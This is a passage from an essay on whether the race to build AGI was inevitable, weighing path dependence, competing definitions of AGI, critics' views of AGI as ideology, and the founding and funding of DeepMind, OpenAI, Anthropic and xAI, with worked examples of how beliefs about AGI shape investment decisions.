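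Saying that a few people matter greatly is also different from saying that history could have ended up almost anywhere. The second claim depends on whether anything pulls events back. Suppose each important decision pushes the course of a technology one unit to the left or right at random. After a hundred decisions, it will typically be about 10 units from where it started (the square root of 100), and it will keep wandering. If competition instead removes half of the accumulated deviation between one decision and the next, the typical distance settles at about 1.2 units, however many decisions follow. People who think history is contingent have the first case in mind, while determinists assume the second. Arthur's model also includes a force, but it pushes the market further from the middle, toward whichever technology is ahead.

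The pull should be strongest where everyone can see which result is better, as in Sutton's example of chess. Laine thinks progress is especially contingent where success is harder to measure, as in how people interact with machines. He believes computer interfaces would be meaningfully worse today if Steve Jobs had never lived. If he is right, individuals may have more influence on the form in which people use AI than on the abilities of the underlying models. That would support Laine's view more on whether AI comes as an agent or a tool than on whether anyone builds powerful models at all.

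The journalist Garrison Lovely argues more broadly that technology comes from deliberate human choices, that people can shape the forces behind those choices, and that no technology is inevitable, even one as tempting as AGI. He makes this argument in a Guardian article, in response to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who told the New York Times in 2019 that "technology happens because it is possible". Altman was deliberately paraphrasing Robert Oppenheimer, who led the scientific work on the atomic bomb. Lovely's book *Obsolete*, which Jacobin reviewed in *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), explains how to stop the race, according to its subtitle.

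Lovely is right that nobody builds an AI system by accident, but a determinist can agree. Each typist who learned QWERTY chose to, yet anyone who knew which keyboards offices used could have predicted that choice. Lovely needs evidence that people in the same position, facing the same incentives, would often have chosen differently. His argument is stronger as a claim about the future, because people may still be able to stop the race even if it was bound to begin.

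### What a few years are worth

A determinist can accept that all three of Drago's decisions made a difference and still argue that they changed only who led the race and when it happened. On this view, another company would have led without OpenAI, and another product would have set off the boom without ChatGPT. That might have happened perhaps five years later, a delay that would matter little over a century.

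A five-year delay in a discovery can matter a great deal to the people living through it. In 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome bombarded uranium with neutrons and split some of the atoms without realising it. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found evidence of fission in Berlin in December 1938, less than a year before the Second World War began. Had Fermi understood his result, physicists in Germany, Italy and elsewhere would have had more than four extra years to think about a bomb before the war. Even if the discovery was inevitable, as a determinist could argue, the delay may have influenced which country built the bomb first, and therefore what happened to a great many people.

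Laine's comment suggests two ways that time helps with AI. The public has longer to understand what is happening and work out which policies to ask for. People can also use the AI they already have to strengthen their position before much more powerful systems arrive. He adds that the benefit to public understanding shrinks quickly if progress is very fast once it gets going.

A late start could make that problem worse. If the price of computation halves every two and a half years, a race that began five years later would start with four times as much computation for the same money. Its competitors might do in months what took the first laboratories years, which would offset some of the delay. Safety research would not gain a full five years either, since much of it needs advanced models to study. A delay is probably most useful if people know it is a delay and use it to prepare, but without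 the early believers, fewer people would have seen a reason to prepare.

Greenblatt has a related doubt about the second of Laine's benefits. He argues that businesses already have huge incentives to make people more productive with AI, and that tools that do so may also speed up AI research. If so, the period in which people working with AI are worth more than AI alone might not get any longer.

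Drago thinks timing could change the outcome too. Companies have the most reason to build AI that assists people when ordinary people still have wages to spend on it. If automation takes away enough of those wages first, he expects the market for assistive AI to shrink until nobody can compete in it, even if such AI would have done well with an earlier start. If he is right, a delay that a determinist would dismiss could decide which kind of AI gets locked in.

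## The case that AGI is an ideology presented as destiny

Determinists and believers in contingency disagree about what started the race, but most of them accept AGI as a meaningful goal. Some critics question the goal itself. They claim that AGI has no settled meaning, so anyone who defines it is also choosing what to value. They also claim that talk of inevitability serves the companies building AGI, and that pursuing it takes money, computing power and talent away from better research. Someone could accept any of these claims and reject the rest.

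### What counts as AGI

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) compares the companies' definitions. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind defines it as AI at least as capable as people at most cognitive tasks, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft says all tasks. The researcher François Chollet looks instead at how efficiently a system learns new skills, because a developer with enough data can train a system to score highly on a familiar task. Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must enter an average American home and make coffee.

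A system could answer any written question better than an expert, but be unable to control a robot and need a person to approve each action.

| Definition | Is this system AGI? |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind: most cognitive tasks | Probably |
| OpenAI: autonomous, most economically valuable work | No, because it is not autonomous |
| Suleyman: all tasks | No, because it cannot do physical work |
| Chollet: efficient learning of new skills | It depends on how the system learns |
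| Wozniak: making coffee in a strange house | No |

Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, sorted influential definitions of AGI by choices of this kind. They argue that no definition can be neutral, because intelligence is a "thick concept", one that both describes and evaluates. Calling behaviour intelligent partly means calling it desirable. Even people who only want a common vocabulary make such choices. Google DeepMind researchers, for example, proposed a scale of "levels of AGI" modelled on the levels of automation for self-driving cars. They left out physical tasks without explaining why, although these are no harder to measure than mental ones.

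Whether an AI counts as transformative can depend on the measure chosen. Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, would call AI "transformative" once employers would unknowingly hire it for 50 per cent of jobs, weighted by money. Suppose an economy has four jobs that pay $200,000 and six that pay $40,000. An AI that can do only the four well-paid jobs covers 77 per cent of the wages and passes. An AI that can do only the other six covers 23 per cent and fails, though it can do more of the jobs. The measure also excludes unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children.

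This is a good reason to ask what people mean when they predict AGI, but it gives us little reason to think they are predicting nothing. Health is also a thick concept, and doctors cure people without having settled its definition. Barnett and colleagues could drop the term AGI and still predict that AI will replace most workers. The definition matters more when something depends on declaring that AGI has arrived, as parts of OpenAI's contract with Microsoft have.

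### Who gains from inevitability

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, who dismissed worries about data centres' effect on the climate by arguing that people are not organised to solve climate change, so AGI offers the best chance of solving it. An expected benefit that large can justify almost any present harm. AI Now adds that the expectation of AGI sustains investment and gives governments an excuse not to regulate the AI already in use, on the grounds that if one company doesn't build AGI, another will.

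Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examined how company leaders make AGI sound like destiny. The study is a close reading of two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Barkett finds four moves in both:

- Each author distances himself from AI hype and then makes sweeping predictions. Amodei criticises AI leaders who see themselves as prophets, but goes on to foresee a doubling of the human lifespan.
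- Each presents AI as the continuation of history. Altman places the "Intelligence Age" after the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages, and reduces decades of disputed research decisions to "deep learning worked".
- Each admits risks, but does not let them change the forecast.
- Each describes a future that seems to need companies like his, without mentioning investors, revenue or competitors.

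Barkett concludes that the companies' position encourages this way of writing, because two rivals with good reasons to sound different used the same structure. Two essays are weak evidence for that, and Barkett leaves Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI to later research. The study does not measure whether the essays persuaded readers, or claim that Altman and Amodei are wrong.

Amodei's claim of inevitability is weaker than Barkett suggests. The main passage cited for it is about democracy and the rule of law. Amodei thinks humanity was already heading toward them, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency", and says AI offers an opportunity to get there sooner. One could accept this prediction about what AI could do for politics and still think that nobody had to build AGI. Altman's essay, which describes a path to the next age, fits Barkett's description better.

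A larger difficulty is that a claim can benefit the person who makes it and still be true. The benefit is a reason to check the claim, but it isn't evidence that the claim is false. AI Now also argues that warnings of catastrophe help the industry, because they too make AI seem all-powerful. If enthusiasm and alarm both count as promotion, someone who sincerely expects powerful AI could say very little that would count against the theory.

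### Where the belief came from

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine whether the forecast is well founded. They divide the debate between "transformationalists", who expect AGI to transform society, and sceptics. They argue that both sides rely less on technical knowledge of AI than on their readings of technological history.

They trace the transformationalist reading to the idea of the singularity, a point at which technology advances so fast that human life as we know it ends. The historian Henry Adams anticipated this idea in the 1900s. He noticed that coal output kept doubling, generalised this into a law of acceleration, and predicted that progress would approach "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge declared the singularity inevitable. Ten years later he gave competition as a further reason, arguing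 that superintelligent machines would be so valuable that people would stop at nothing to build them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil then argued that although each technology eventually levels off, a new one takes over, so overall progress keeps growing exponentially.

Kurzweil's long-standing opponent, Theodore Modis, thinks the whole process will level off in an S-curve. Early data can't show whether he is right. Suppose a technology starts at 1 unit, roughly doubles every year, and can never exceed 1,000. After five years it has reached about 31, compared with 32 under unlimited doubling. After ten years the figures are 506 and 1,024.

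Modis's reading of history is no more reliable than Kurzweil's. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent, but about 92 per cent of Americans are now online. Economists have offered sceptics better evidence. One group estimated in 2020 that research productivity halves about every 13 years, so a field has to double its research effort over that period to keep advancing at the same pace.

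Fisher and Severini still think believers carry the heavier burden of argument. They must show that non-biological intelligence is possible and recognisable, that the patterns of history persist over the long run, and that exponential progress will continue. Anyone who calls AGI inevitable must be certain of all three. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil, who extends his law back to the Big Bang. But it is too demanding for someone who predicts AGI within a few years because models have been improving quickly, since recent trends would only have to last that long. People therefore have more to prove the further ahead they forecast and the more certainty they claim.

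They end by suggesting that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors came to believe it was. That would make the belief partly self-fulfilling, although belief can only lead people to try a method, not make it work.

Gebru and Torres (2024) argue that the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century. In their view, eugenicists' racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people trying to build AGI, who produce systems that harm marginalised groups and concentrate power. They call the set of beliefs behind this pursuit TESCREAL. The T stands for transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to extend their lives and abilities. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents the paper as the start of an answer to how AGI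 became a dominant goal.

Brennan questions whether the label is informative in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*. In 2024, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, who share many of the critics' concerns, warned that AGI sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their opponents as more uniform than they are. An idea's origins are also weak evidence against it. Francis Galton and Karl Pearson promoted eugenics while developing much of modern statistics, but the correlation coefficient is still sound.

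An idea's ancestry matters more when researchers inherit a questionable method along with it. Psychologists infer a general factor of human intelligence, called *g*, from the fact that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Critics object that the tests disadvantage some groups, and that many different causes could produce the same correlations. The second objection also applies to research that looks for an equivalent of *g* in AI systems.

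### What happened to the other goals

Even if all these arguments fail, AGI may still be a bad goal for research. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) describe six traps that talk of AGI makes worse. The one closest to path dependence is the "goal lottery", in which luck, circumstances or incentives lead a field to adopt a goal whose scientific, engineering or social merit does not justify it. They think OpenAI's definition of AGI in terms of economic value is an example. Another is the pursuit of top scores on popular benchmarks, which brings researchers money and prestige but gives users little information about how a model will perform for them.

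Their historical example is the decades in which most researchers neglected neural networks, while industry in the 1980s invested in expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules. The example partly supports the determinist, because neural networks came back, much as Sutton's bitter lesson would predict, and now underlie every large language model. But a neglected goal may not come back the way this neglected method did, because people who want different things won't agree on what would count as doing better.

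A goal chosen by luck may still be a good one. In Liebowitz and Margolis's terms, a lottery establishes only first-degree path dependence. To show a loss, the critics need to identify more valuable work that researchers would otherwise have done. They recommend spreading computing power more evenly over many specific goals, and cite research in which diverse groups solved problems better. They do not estimate the loss from the present concentration, although other researchers have tried to measure how far the field has narrowed.

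Whether the pursuit of AGI leaves less money for other AI research depends on how much of the money would have gone to AI research anyway. Suppose AI research would have a budget of 10 units without AGI as its goal. If the prospect of AGI raises the budget to 100 and AGI projects take 85, other research gets 15, which is more than it would have had. If the budget rises only to 30 and AGI projects take 25, other research gets 5, half of what it would have had. The supply of skilled researchers is harder to increase than funding, so AGI projects could leave other work short of researchers even while total spending rises.

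Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede in the paper's conclusion that someone might define AGI carefully enough to avoid the traps. They think this is unlikely to work, because the attraction of AGI is that it gives the whole field a single purpose, and they want the field to have many.

### What rhetoric leaves unexplained

Rhetoric about machine intelligence was not enough to create a race in the 1980s. The Reagan administration set up the Strategic Computing Initiative to advance AI in general. AI Now recounts that the programme's supporters promised new military capabilities and business opportunities, and feared that Japan would dominate AI. The government spent a billion dollars, and the programme failed even by its own standards. AI Now presents this as a warning about today's promises, but it is also evidence that promises, rivalry and public money don't produce capable AI by themselves.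 The obvious candidate to explain why the results are so different this time is that the methods now work.

AI Now also cited an early 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of nearly 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. It dismissed FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, as a test of closed-ended questions and a poor proxy for the cures and discoveries the companies promise. When the hardest tier of FrontierMath appeared in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 per cent of it. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6 per cent on a corrected version, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. The questions are still closed-ended, and the researchers could still be right about AGI, but storytelling cannot make a model solve mathematics problems. A story about the distant future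 also does not explain why customers now pay billions of dollars a year for the models, since most of them want help with their immediate work.

The critics' best answer is that success at a goal does not show that it was the only goal available. Fletcher and Khan argue this by tracing today's chatbots back to the decisions that made them possible and the alternatives people abandoned. One turning point was OpenAI's decision to sell access to GPT-3 instead of releasing the model for others to build on. The abandoned alternatives they list include open collaboration on such models and better protection for OpenAI's long-term research on controlling highly capable AI. They conclude that the laboratories' commercial success is no evidence that theirs was the only credible route to AGI.

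Fletcher and Khan label many of their links between events as hypotheses, so the study is more useful as an argument than as a history. Most of their alternatives would have changed who built AGI, or something close to it, and how openly, but not the goal. They also mention smaller, specialised systems, which are closer to what Gebru and Torres want when they urge researchers to work on defined tasks that they can make safe.

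AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows that research on a defined task can produce something of great value. However, it came from DeepMind, whose stated long-term aim was AGI. That ambition may have attracted the people and money that made AlphaFold possible, or perhaps a laboratory devoted to biology could have built it too.

Fletcher and Khan say that people chose today's course without recognising its full consequences, and that it looks inevitable only in retrospect. But they say the alternatives lost because of pressure from competitors and the need for investment and revenue. Determinists expect those same forces to push any other founders in the same direction.

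## Did belief in AGI create the laboratories?

Competition and the need for revenue can put pressure on a laboratory's founders only once it exists, and somebody has to fund it before it has anything to sell. A rough test of Laine's claim about belief is whether an investor who wanted ordinary returns, and gave AGI no weight, would have funded each laboratory when it was founded. If so, the belief may have been unnecessary. If not, the laboratory needed believers, though there might have been plenty of them.

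### DeepMind, 2010

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman started DeepMind in London in 2010 to build general intelligence. They had no product, and it would be two years before a result in image recognition convinced most researchers of the power of neural networks. Peter Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund, was an early backer. Hassabis and Legg had met Thiel through the Singularity Summit, a conference about machines overtaking human intelligence. Another early backer, Jaan Tallinn, had helped build Skype and feared that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. Musk also invested, and later said he had done it to keep an eye on AI rather than for the return.

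An ordinary investor would probably have turned DeepMind down in 2010, when hardly anyone could have forecast that Google would buy it in 2014 for a reported price of more than $500 million. Thiel's motive is harder to judge, because venture capitalists make long-odds bets for a living, and he may have seen AGI simply as a reason to expect a large profit. His firm, Founders Fund, also backed Vicarious, a Californian company that started in the same year as DeepMind with much the same aim. So more than one group wanted to build AGI in 2010, but they went to some of the same few people for money.

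### OpenAI's first emails

OpenAI's founding is much better documented because of a lawsuit. Musk sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, claiming that they had turned a charity he had funded into a business. He needed to show that the founders had promised a charity, while OpenAI wanted to show that he had agreed to a for-profit company and left because he couldn't control it. GeekWire, whose reporter went through more than 200 documents, describes the exhibits from Musk's side as a partial record selected to support his claims. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 1* (2026) limited the parties to exhibits from the lists they had submitted. The fullest public summary, The Verge's *All the evidence revealed so far in Musk v. Altman* (2026), covers three days of releases.

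The trial did not settle what the founders had intended. In May 2026 the jury found unanimously that Musk had sued too late, and the judge agreed, so neither ruled on the central accusation (Michigan Public, 2026). Musk has promised to appeal.

This kind of selection distorts the evidence on some questions more than others. Musk's lawyers had a strong reason to produce any email from 2015 in which Altman or his co-founder Greg Brockman planned to get rich from AGI, and The Verge lists none. That is some evidence against such a plan, though the list is far from complete.

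Altman sent the first important email to Musk on 25 May 2015, when he ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator. He thought humanity almost definitely could not be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He proposed a "Manhattan Project for AI" that might attract many of the top fifty researchers. A nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would earn what people earn at a successful start-up. Musk replied that it was probably worth a conversation.

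A month later Altman proposed a mission for the laboratory, to "create the first general AI and use it for individual empowerment". He wanted safety to be a "first-class requirement" and suggested five people to govern the laboratory: himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Musk replied, "Agree on all."

Google owned DeepMind, and Musk has said that OpenAI exists because his friend Larry Page, Google's co-founder, did not take AI safety seriously enough. In November 2015 Musk suggested calling the laboratory Freemind, in contrast to what he called DeepMind's "one-ring-to-rule-them-all approach". He was already running Tesla and SpaceX, but explained that if he really thought AI might be the biggest near-term threat to human existence, "action should follow belief".

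The founders wrote like this in private, so they were probably not inventing a motive for the public. If anything, they toned it down. The December 2015 announcement promised to advance "digital intelligence" for humanity's benefit, which is vaguer than building the first general AI. But the founders also knew that such language could help them recruit. Musk wrote that the "whole point" of the announcement was to attract talented people, since OpenAI would pay less than its competitors. The following month Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, wrote that it would make sense to be less open as they got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment. Musk replied, "Yup." The belief in AGI therefore looks sincere, although the commitment to openness was at least partly tactical.

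Nobody could earn a return on OpenAI in 2015 because it was a nonprofit, but a for-profit version could probably have found investors. DeepMind's sale had just shown that a good team of AI researchers was worth hundreds of millions of dollars to a large company, and Altman was soon warning Musk that salaries in the field would push costs above his budget. But investors who wanted to repeat DeepMind's success would have expected OpenAI to sell itself to Google or one of its peers. They seem much less likely to have funded a laboratory whose purpose was to stay independent of Google.

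The sums were also smaller than the publicity suggested. OpenAI announced commitments of a billion dollars, the figure behind Drago's argument about its donors, but its tax returns list revenue of about $13 million for 2016 and $33 million for 2017, nearly all of it from donations. Musk contributed $38 million, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026), although in 2023 he publicly put it at around $100 million. Many rich people could have afforded $38 million, which weakens the idea that OpenAI was possible only because of one extraordinary act of generosity. Few of them were offering, however. By October 2015 Gates had not committed, and Altman expected nothing from Mark Zuckerberg, who had his own AI laboratory at Facebook.

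### Who would control AGI

By 2017 the founders had agreed that donations would not pay for the computers they wanted. In July, after Musk shared an article about Chinese AI, Brockman sketched a path from nonprofit to for-profit company in 2018 and eventually to a government project, for which he wrote two question marks instead of a date.

They then fell out over who would run the company. Brockman and Sutskever proposed a division of shares that gave Musk 51.2 per cent and the other three founders 11 per cent each. They would accept Musk's control for two or three years, but wanted an ironclad guarantee that nobody would have absolute control of AGI after that. Musk wanted to be in charge at first and said his control would fade quickly. In an email that September, the two reminded him that the purpose of OpenAI was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". They wrote that they shared his fear that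 Hassabis might create one, so it was a bad idea to build a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They also asked Altman whether AGI was really his main motivation, and why he cared so much about the title of chief executive. Musk said he'd had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until they committed to staying.

OpenAI had fewer than a hundred employees at the time, and its best-known project was a program that played the video game *Dota 2*. People do not usually negotiate over who might use such an organisation to rule the world unless they take the possibility seriously. The emails are therefore good evidence of both belief and ambition. Someone who believes that AGI will decide the future has an unusually strong reason to want to be in charge of it, so it makes little sense to ask which motive was the real one.

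In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI founder who had moved to Tesla, agreed that OpenAI could not raise enough money to compete. He proposed attaching it to Tesla, whose cars might eventually pay for the research. Musk thought that even then the chance of being a counterweight to Google was small, though not zero. The others refused to join Tesla or let him take over, and he left the board in February. In December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant at "0%. Not 1%", unless it changed dramatically and found billions of dollars a year.

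Musk believed in AGI as strongly as ever, and he moved his effort to Tesla because he expected OpenAI to lose. He was wrong about that, though he had a point about OpenAI's need for money. Believers could start a laboratory for tens of millions of dollars, but to keep it in a race with Google they needed investors who had more money and wanted something in return.

### Microsoft's billion

Microsoft is the best test of the ordinary investor, because its executives looked at OpenAI repeatedly and wrote down what they thought.

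Microsoft's first interest in OpenAI had little to do with AGI. Hours after OpenAI announced its founding in 2015, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, asked his staff whether Microsoft had been invited to take part, since Amazon's cloud business was among the donors. In 2016 Microsoft won the account from Amazon by selling OpenAI about $60 million of computing for $10 million. In an internal presentation, Microsoft described a "halo effect" for Azure, its cloud business.

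OpenAI's computing costs then grew, and in August 2017 Altman asked Microsoft for computing worth around $300 million at list prices, mostly to continue the *Dota 2* work. According to Windows Central, Jason Zander, who ran Azure, replied that the deal would have to bring in more than $500 million of extra revenue that Microsoft couldn't get more efficiently elsewhere. Microsoft said no, and OpenAI took the project to Google, the company it existed to counterbalance.

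Microsoft's executives were no keener in January 2018. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a "bucket of undifferentiated GPUs", the chips used to train AI. Harry Shum, the head of AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough in AGI. Their main reason to keep helping was defensive. Sherwood News' *Emails show Microsoft wasn’t impressed by OpenAI’s early work* (2026) quotes Zander's worst case, in which OpenAI would leave for Amazon, criticise Azure, and then produce a big innovation for a competitor. So at least one very rich company judged OpenAI by ordinary commercial standards in 2017 and 2018, and both times decided it was not worth the price.

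Eighteen months later Microsoft invested a billion dollars. Scott had given his reasons in a June 2019 email to Nadella and Gates, *Thoughts on OpenAI* (Nadella and Scott, 2019). He had been highly dismissive while DeepMind, OpenAI and Google Brain, another Google research group, competed at what he called game-playing stunts. He changed his mind when they used the infrastructure from that work to build language models that Microsoft couldn't easily copy.

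His example was BERT, a language model from Google. Microsoft had the design for the larger version of BERT, with 340 million parameters, but still took about six months to train it because its computing systems weren't good enough. By then, Google had spent a year putting BERT into products and starting on bigger models. One measure of how well Google's search engine answered questions had just jumped by 10 percentage points, and Gmail's suggestions for finishing a sentence were getting "scarily good". Scott thought Microsoft was several years behind in the scale of its machine learning. Nadella forwarded the email to Amy Hood, the chief financial officer, to explain why he wanted the deal.

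This is ordinary competition over search and email, and the readable part of the message does not mention AGI. But the message came out in the antitrust case against Google, which concerned such products, and redactions cover most of what Confino (2024) describes as four pages. Other documents also suggest a commercial motive. Hood expected Microsoft to make far more from OpenAI's spending on Azure than from its share of OpenAI's profits. When the companies announced the deal, Altman called AGI the most important technological development in human history. OpenAI's founders had been bolder about AGI in private than in public, whereas Microsoft's executives wrote about Azure and Gmail in their private emails and kept the grand language for the announcement.

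OpenAI's 2018 term sheet had advised its other investors to see their investment "in the spirit of a donation", partly because nobody could know what role money would play after AGI. Jared Birchall, who managed Musk's money, read the same document and saw a "pretty plain vanilla" for-profit structure that was hard to reconcile with a noble cause. Microsoft supplied 85 per cent of the investors' money in the new company, so the rest put in about $176 million between them.

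OpenAI capped first-round investors' profits at 100 times their investment. An investor who wants 20 per cent a year for ten years needs to get back about six times the original sum on average (1.2¹⁰ ≈ 6.2), so a chance of about 6 per cent of reaching the cap is enough. Someone could therefore have thought AGI very unlikely and still invested for the money. This makes it difficult, from 2019 onward, to tell investors who believed in AGI from those who were willing to bet on an unlikely outcome.

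Microsoft and Google would probably have competed over language models even without OpenAI. According to Nadella's testimony, Gates wanted Microsoft to build its own AI, and Google's progress with BERT would have alarmed Scott whether or not Altman had ever written to Musk. However, Scott attributed the capabilities he feared to the scale of ambition at the three laboratories, two of which had AGI as their stated aim. He wrote that this ambition had driven everything from data centres to programming tools, while Microsoft's own deep learning teams were small and their ambitions constrained.

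### Anthropic and xAI

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They expected larger models to become very powerful and disagreed with OpenAI about how to develop them safely. OpenAI had been selling access to GPT-3 since the summer of 2020, and Microsoft had paid for a licence. Some of Anthropic's founders had led the work on that model, so an ordinary venture capital firm might well have backed the new company.

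Their first backers, though, came largely from the same small circle as before. Tallinn led Anthropic's opening round of $124 million, and Moskovitz took part. The next year Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency trader later convicted of fraud, led a round of $580 million. He too belonged to the effective altruism movement, many of whose members regard AI as a threat to humanity's survival. This doesn't prove that other investors would have refused. Founders worried about safety might prefer investors who share that worry, and such investors can also want a profit.

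By the time Musk founded xAI in 2023, starting an AI laboratory no longer required unusual beliefs. ChatGPT had reached 100 million users within two months, and Microsoft had just put another $10 billion into OpenAI. Musk still gave a grander reason. When Altman texted him in February 2023, calling him "my hero" and saying how much his public attacks on OpenAI hurt, Musk apologised for the hurt but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake". In March he registered xAI and signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training more powerful models for six months. OpenAI's lawyers had an obvious interest in presenting him as a jealous competitor, but the judge accepted in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) that his credibility and financial incentives, including his interest in xAI, were at issue.

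### Were the founders' reasons interchangeable?

Even if every founder sincerely believed in AGI, that belief may not explain much about why they started the laboratories. Some readers of the emails think Musk would have found a reason to start one whatever Page had said to him, because people like Musk and Altman want to do the most important thing in the world and assume they would do it best.

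Musk's record fits this fairly well. In 2015 he saw the danger as Page's indifference to safety, by 2017 as Hassabis becoming a dictator, and by 2020 as Microsoft, which he said had "essentially captured" OpenAI. His answer each time was a laboratory under his own influence: first OpenAI, then Tesla's AI team, and finally xAI. Because his answer stayed the same as the danger he cited changed, those dangers probably don't explain much of why he chose it.

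But even if any quarrel would have led Musk to OpenAI, the company still depended on someone with his money, fame and fear of AI. Altman apparently thought so. In the text message that called Musk his hero, he also wrote, "I don't think OpenAI would have happened without you," as Fortune (2026) reported. He may have been exaggerating to placate Musk, who was angry, though he had no reason to expect that a jury would read the message. Besides giving money, Musk helped recruit researchers, asked Nvidia's chief executive for one of the first units of a new supercomputer, and pitched the *Dota 2* project to Nadella.

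The stronger version of the objection is that Google would have had rivals with or without these people. Facebook had its laboratory before OpenAI existed, Amazon and Microsoft were competing to supply computing power, and the commercial value was obvious once language models improved search. These facts make some kind of AI race very hard to avoid, but whether the rivals would have aimed at AGI is less clear. Microsoft had the money and the researchers, and until 2019 it used them mainly to make better products. Eric Horvitz, its chief scientist, once suggested to Brockman that they work together on "extending human intellect with AI" instead of beating humans, but he sensed little interest.

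The believers' early spending was small compared with later investment. OpenAI received about $46 million in its first two years, less than a twentieth of Microsoft's first investment. This resembles the case in which a race needs only a few believers and could easily be delayed or never happen if they don't find each other. The network of funders was also small. Musk helped fund DeepMind and OpenAI before starting xAI, and Tallinn backed both DeepMind and Anthropic. But this is weak evidence that nobody else would have funded a laboratory, because people with the same idea had less reason to do so once these existed.

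### "If it's going to happen anyway"

In an email of May 2015, Altman started from the determinist's premise that nobody can stop AI and used it as the reason to found another laboratory. OpenAI's founders thought Google was already winning a race to build it, and that their entry would make the result safer. Anthropic's founders later reasoned about OpenAI in much the same way, and so did Musk when he started xAI. The belief that AI was inevitable thus helped increase the number of companies building it.

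The premise that AI would be developed without OpenAI may have been correct, since DeepMind had Google's money and would have carried on. But a second laboratory would not necessarily make AI development safer, and competition between the two could change when AI arrives. In January 2016 DeepMind's Demis Hassabis objected to OpenAI's plan to publish its work, which he called "actually very dangerous".

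The founders briefly considered other options. Altman and Musk had discussed a public letter calling for regulation, but in June 2015 Altman advised holding it back until the laboratory was under way. In February 2018 Shivon Zilis, an adviser to Musk who later joined OpenAI's board, urged him to find a way to slow Hassabis down, which she thought was the only clearly good thing anyone could do. Musk doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way" and suggested a phone call.

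None of the emails The Verge describes contains an estimate of how much sooner AGI might come because OpenAI existed. Karpathy came closest in January 2018, when he warned that a laboratory that published its research but couldn't compete "might in fact be making things worse", since Google could copy any advance and apply it at a larger scale, and he proposed finding more money for OpenAI to address this.

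## How beliefs about timelines and rivals change decisions

OpenAI's founders could act on their belief in AGI for tens of millions of dollars. A company that wants to spend $100 billion on data centres has far more to lose if AGI doesn't arrive, so its managers' beliefs about how likely AGI is and how soon it will arrive matter more.

Suppose that being first to AGI would be worth $2 trillion to a company, and that a $100 billion project would raise its chance of being first by 20 percentage points. If AGI were certain to arrive within the period, the project would be worth $400 billion. If AGI is only 25 per cent likely, the project is worth $100 billion, the same as its cost. A board that puts the chance of AGI at 10 per cent should therefore reject the project, and a board that puts it at 40 per cent should approve it, even if the two companies have the same engineers, chips and money.

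Revenue from ordinary products lowers the chance of AGI needed to justify the investment. If the data centres also earn $80 billion from products such as chatbots and coding assistants, the expected return from AGI has to cover only the remaining $20 billion, so a 5 per cent chance is enough.

| Earnings from ordinary products | Lowest chance of AGI at which the project pays |
|---|---|
| None | 25% |
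| $40 billion | 15% |
| $80 billion | 5% |
| $100 billion or more | 0% |

Beliefs about AGI affect a company's decision less as revenue grows. In the last row, a company that thinks AGI is nonsense makes the same decision as one that expects it next year.

But belief matters again when the company considers expanding. Ordinary customers will probably pay less for a second set of data centres than for the first. If the company spends another $100 billion on building, earns only $20 billion from these customers and adds another 20 points, the threshold returns to 20 per cent. Even in an industry with large revenues, beliefs about AGI can determine how far companies build beyond what their customers want.

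### Meta's bet

Mark Zuckerberg made a version of this argument to investors in October 2025, on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025). He said that some people expected superintelligence within a few years and others in five, seven or more, but he did not say who was right. He wanted to "aggressively front-load building capacity" so that Meta would be ready if the most optimistic forecasts proved correct. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the extra computing power in its core business, and at worst it would slow construction until it needed the capacity it had already built. If he was right about the core business, Meta was near the bottom of the table, where a small chance of AGI justifies a very large project.

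In June 2025, Zuckerberg put Meta's AI work under a new organisation, Meta Superintelligence Labs, and told staff in a memo obtained by Fortune (2025) that superintelligence was "coming into sight". In a public letter on 30 July, Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that the rest of the decade was likely to be decisive for the path the technology takes.

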